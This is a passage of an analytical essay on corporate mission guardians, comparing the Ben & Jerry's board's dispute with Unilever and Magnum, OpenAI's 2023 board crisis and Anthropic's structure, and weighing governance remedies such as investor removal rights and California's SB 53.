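In July 2021 the directors decided to end sales in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Avi Zinger's licence to make and sell its ice cream in Israel when it expired at the end of 2022. Without the directors' approval, the chief executive added a promise to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". Israeli law forbids companies to refuse sales in the territories while selling in Israel, so Fried and Reiter conclude that the directors could have achieved their aim only by leaving Israel altogether.

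At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities, and Zinger sued. In June 2022, Unilever settled by giving him permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names. He had previously needed a licence from Ben & Jerry's, whose directors had wanted to stop the sales.

The directors sued Unilever and settled that December. The settlement included two payments of $2.5 million for human rights groups, and a later amendment added $2 million a year for Palestinian almond farmers. In November 2024 they sued again, accusing Unilever of blocking public statements, including ones about Gaza. They later added claims that Unilever had forced out a chief executive who supported their activism. Unilever denied censoring the brand and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily. According to BakeryandSnacks' *Ben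 & Jerry’s and Unilever’s court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026), Unilever also argued that the social mission had to remain nonpartisan.

Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate business, The Magnum Ice Cream Company, which became independent in December 2025. New bylaws then limited Ben & Jerry's independent directors to nine years, including years already served. This removed chair Anuradha Mittal and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned because they would not sign Magnum's code of conduct. By late January, six of the board's eight members had left, and the other two had links to Magnum and Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

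On 21 August 2026, federal judge Kevin Castel in Manhattan dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports that he held that neither the independent directors nor the Ben & Jerry's Foundation could sue on the company's behalf. The merger agreement gave the directors authority over the mission, but he found that their powers were "limited and outlined exhaustively" and did not include bringing such a lawsuit, according to DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever* (2026). The directors may still challenge the new eligibility rules and pursue the missed payments on their own behalf.

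Five days later Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace the foundation. Its co-founder Ben Cohen said that the company had added the directors improperly and was undermining the mission's independence (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). A spokesperson replied that the appointments followed the merger agreement and the company remained committed to its progressive values.

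A company that wants mission directors to resist its owner must therefore give them more than responsibility for the mission. The charter or contract should specify whether they can sue, who pays for the lawsuit, and whether the owner can change the rules on who may serve. OpenAI's foundation is better protected on the last point, because it appoints the company's directors and the company does not own it.

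### Can guardians do too much?

Fried and Reiter call people in these positions "self-appointed mission guardians" and argue that companies should be wary of giving them power over investors. They point out that a mission is hard to measure, so a company can't reward people for benefiting humanity the way it can pay managers according to profit. Investors also can't fire guardians who displease them. Without such rewards or supervision, guardians may do too little for the mission or take drastic steps that fail.

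In the worst case, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble", guardians harm investors and achieve the opposite of their own aim. Fried and Reiter think this happened at both Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI. Ben & Jerry's directors damaged Unilever and left the ice cream on sale in Israel permanently. OpenAI's directors nearly destroyed the company, but Altman stayed, and most of the directors and some of the most safety-minded researchers eventually left. Sutskever founded a competing company, as did Mira Murati, who had briefly replaced Altman.

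The evidence for harm to investors is mixed. Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value around the time of the Israel announcement, but it had also just published disappointing results, so the announcement can't explain the whole fall. OpenAI's investors were in danger of losing everything but did not. An employee share sale three months later valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Fried discloses that he has served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

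It is also hard to show that OpenAI's directors made AI less safe. We don't know what Altman would have done at Microsoft with several hundred of OpenAI's staff, or whether Sutskever and Murati would have stayed if the board had never acted. The case against Ben & Jerry's directors is stronger, because their goal was clear and the sales continued. But they did obtain a promise of money for Palestinian farmers, and may have saved a factory in 2008.

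Not all investors want weaker guardians. According to BakeryandSnacks, a group of Magnum's shareholders has asked how the company will preserve the independence of the Ben & Jerry's board, because they fear that the conflict will damage the brand. Customers who buy the ice cream for the brand's politics may stop if those politics disappear.

Fried and Reiter's remedy is to let a large majority of investors remove the guardians, as Anthropic does. They expect investors not to use this power if humanity is really at risk, partly for fear of public criticism. This is the weakest step in their argument, because in a real dispute the danger would probably be uncertain, and people with billions of dollars at stake could easily persuade themselves that the guardians were overreacting.

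### Or will they yield to money?

People more often worry that guardians will do too little. Tallarita wrote soon after the OpenAI crisis that even creative structures "will struggle to tame the profit motive" because AI companies need so much cash.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* builds on a theory about listed companies by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. A bidder might offer stockholders a high price because it plans to cut costs by polluting more. A small stockholder may dislike the plan but feel little responsibility for it, knowing that a few shares won't decide the outcome, and so sell. Directors who want to keep the company independent then have to raise profits by polluting more themselves, before a bidder can take over. Over time the company gives up its social aims although nobody wanted that result, a process Hart and Zingales call amoral drift.

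In 2023, OpenAI had no public stockholders and faced no threat of a takeover. The note argues that employees and suppliers put pressure on it instead, and calls them "superstakeholders" because they own a share of the profits and the company can't operate without them. An employee whose shares were worth $1 million at OpenAI's $29 billion valuation would have had about $2.8 million at $80 billion. After Altman's dismissal, outside investors began pulling out of deals to buy employees' shares and considered valuing them at zero. Employees may also have admired Altman or distrusted the board, so their signatures don't prove they acted for money.

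If pay is the problem, a company could change it. The note suggests giving employees more shares if the company meets safety goals over three years, and fewer if it has accidents. But someone would have to measure safety honestly, and some dangers might not appear until long after then. A company could also borrow from lenders whose loans turn into shares if it abandons its mission. The new shares would dilute the existing owners' stakes, so the owners would have a reason to defend the mission. But few lenders would offer such terms, and none could easily supply the sums that AI companies need.

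Ben & Jerry's directors don't fit this account well. They kept fighting after Unilever cut off the foundation's funding of about $5 million a year in June 2025, and they had no shares whose value depended on making peace with Unilever. They lost because the company's owner could rewrite the rules, so guardians can fail even when they refuse to give in.

### Too few cases to choose between them

Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have combined outside investors with guardians whose mission sharply conflicts with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They count the first two as failures and note that only Anthropic gave investors a way to remove the guardians.

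Two failures out of two would not be surprising even if such arrangements often worked. If each had a 50% chance of failing, both would fail one time in four. With a 30% chance each, both would fail about one time in eleven. The three companies also differ in size, industry and the powers of their guardians, so Anthropic's calmer record may have nothing to do with its supermajority provision. Fried and Reiter list several other possible reasons, including the company's youth and the people in charge.

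The same events can also support both theories. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, which fits the theory that guardians have too much power, but then yielded and took him back, which fits the theory that they have too little. At Ben & Jerry's, Fried and Reiter treated the guardians as fully protected from the owner, but Magnum's new rules removed them within weeks. Fried and Reiter reply that the directors were challenging those rules in court, and that everyone had treated the directors as irremovable for more than four years. They published in May 2026, before Castel's ruling. If the new rules survive the rest of the case, Ben & Jerry's will be better evidence that guardians have too little power than that they have too much.

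A clearer test would be whether a company's guardians could stop a profitable and dangerous project for a year and keep their jobs. There is no public example of this at any of the three. Fried and Reiter doubt that OpenAI's present directors will try to stop such a project, because engineers could take it to a rival. They expect the risk of another crisis to grow as new directors arrive with different views.

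### Leaving the job to public law

Toner and McCauley concluded from the crisis that AI companies must not govern themselves, and made that argument in The Economist in May 2024. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* similarly concludes that citizens who take the dangers of AI seriously should not leave the solution to private arrangements. A company's charter also cannot bind its competitors. Fried and Reiter point out that if one careful company gives up a dangerous project, its competitors can take it over, whereas a law can bind them all.

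California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is an example. It covers companies that train AI models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and puts its main duties on those with over $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Companies must also report serious safety incidents to the state, and may not punish certain employees who warn of catastrophic dangers.

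These duties apply to Google and Meta as well as to OpenAI and Anthropic, whatever their charters say. Investors don't have to agree to them, and neither a founder nor a stockholder vote can remove them. California's elected attorney general enforces the law in court. The judge has to decide whether the company followed its own published rules, which is much easier than deciding what benefits humanity.

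The law still lets each company write its own framework and loosen it later, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Under this law, Anthropic could therefore have dropped its promise to pause, provided it explained why. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, so Tallarita's worry about overstretched officials applies here too.

The penalties are also small for companies of this size. Suppose the company in the delayed-model example had promised in its framework to finish the extra safety work, but released the model early to earn the $4 billion. The law allows a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, which is less than bad publicity or a lost customer could easily cost the company. A court would have to find at least 4,000 violations to take away the profit.

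A duty to the mission could still matter under such a law, because SB 53 does not specify how much risk is acceptable. A board that puts safety first might write a stricter framework than a rival's, and the attorney general could then enforce it. But if the stricter framework became expensive, that board or its successor could rewrite it.
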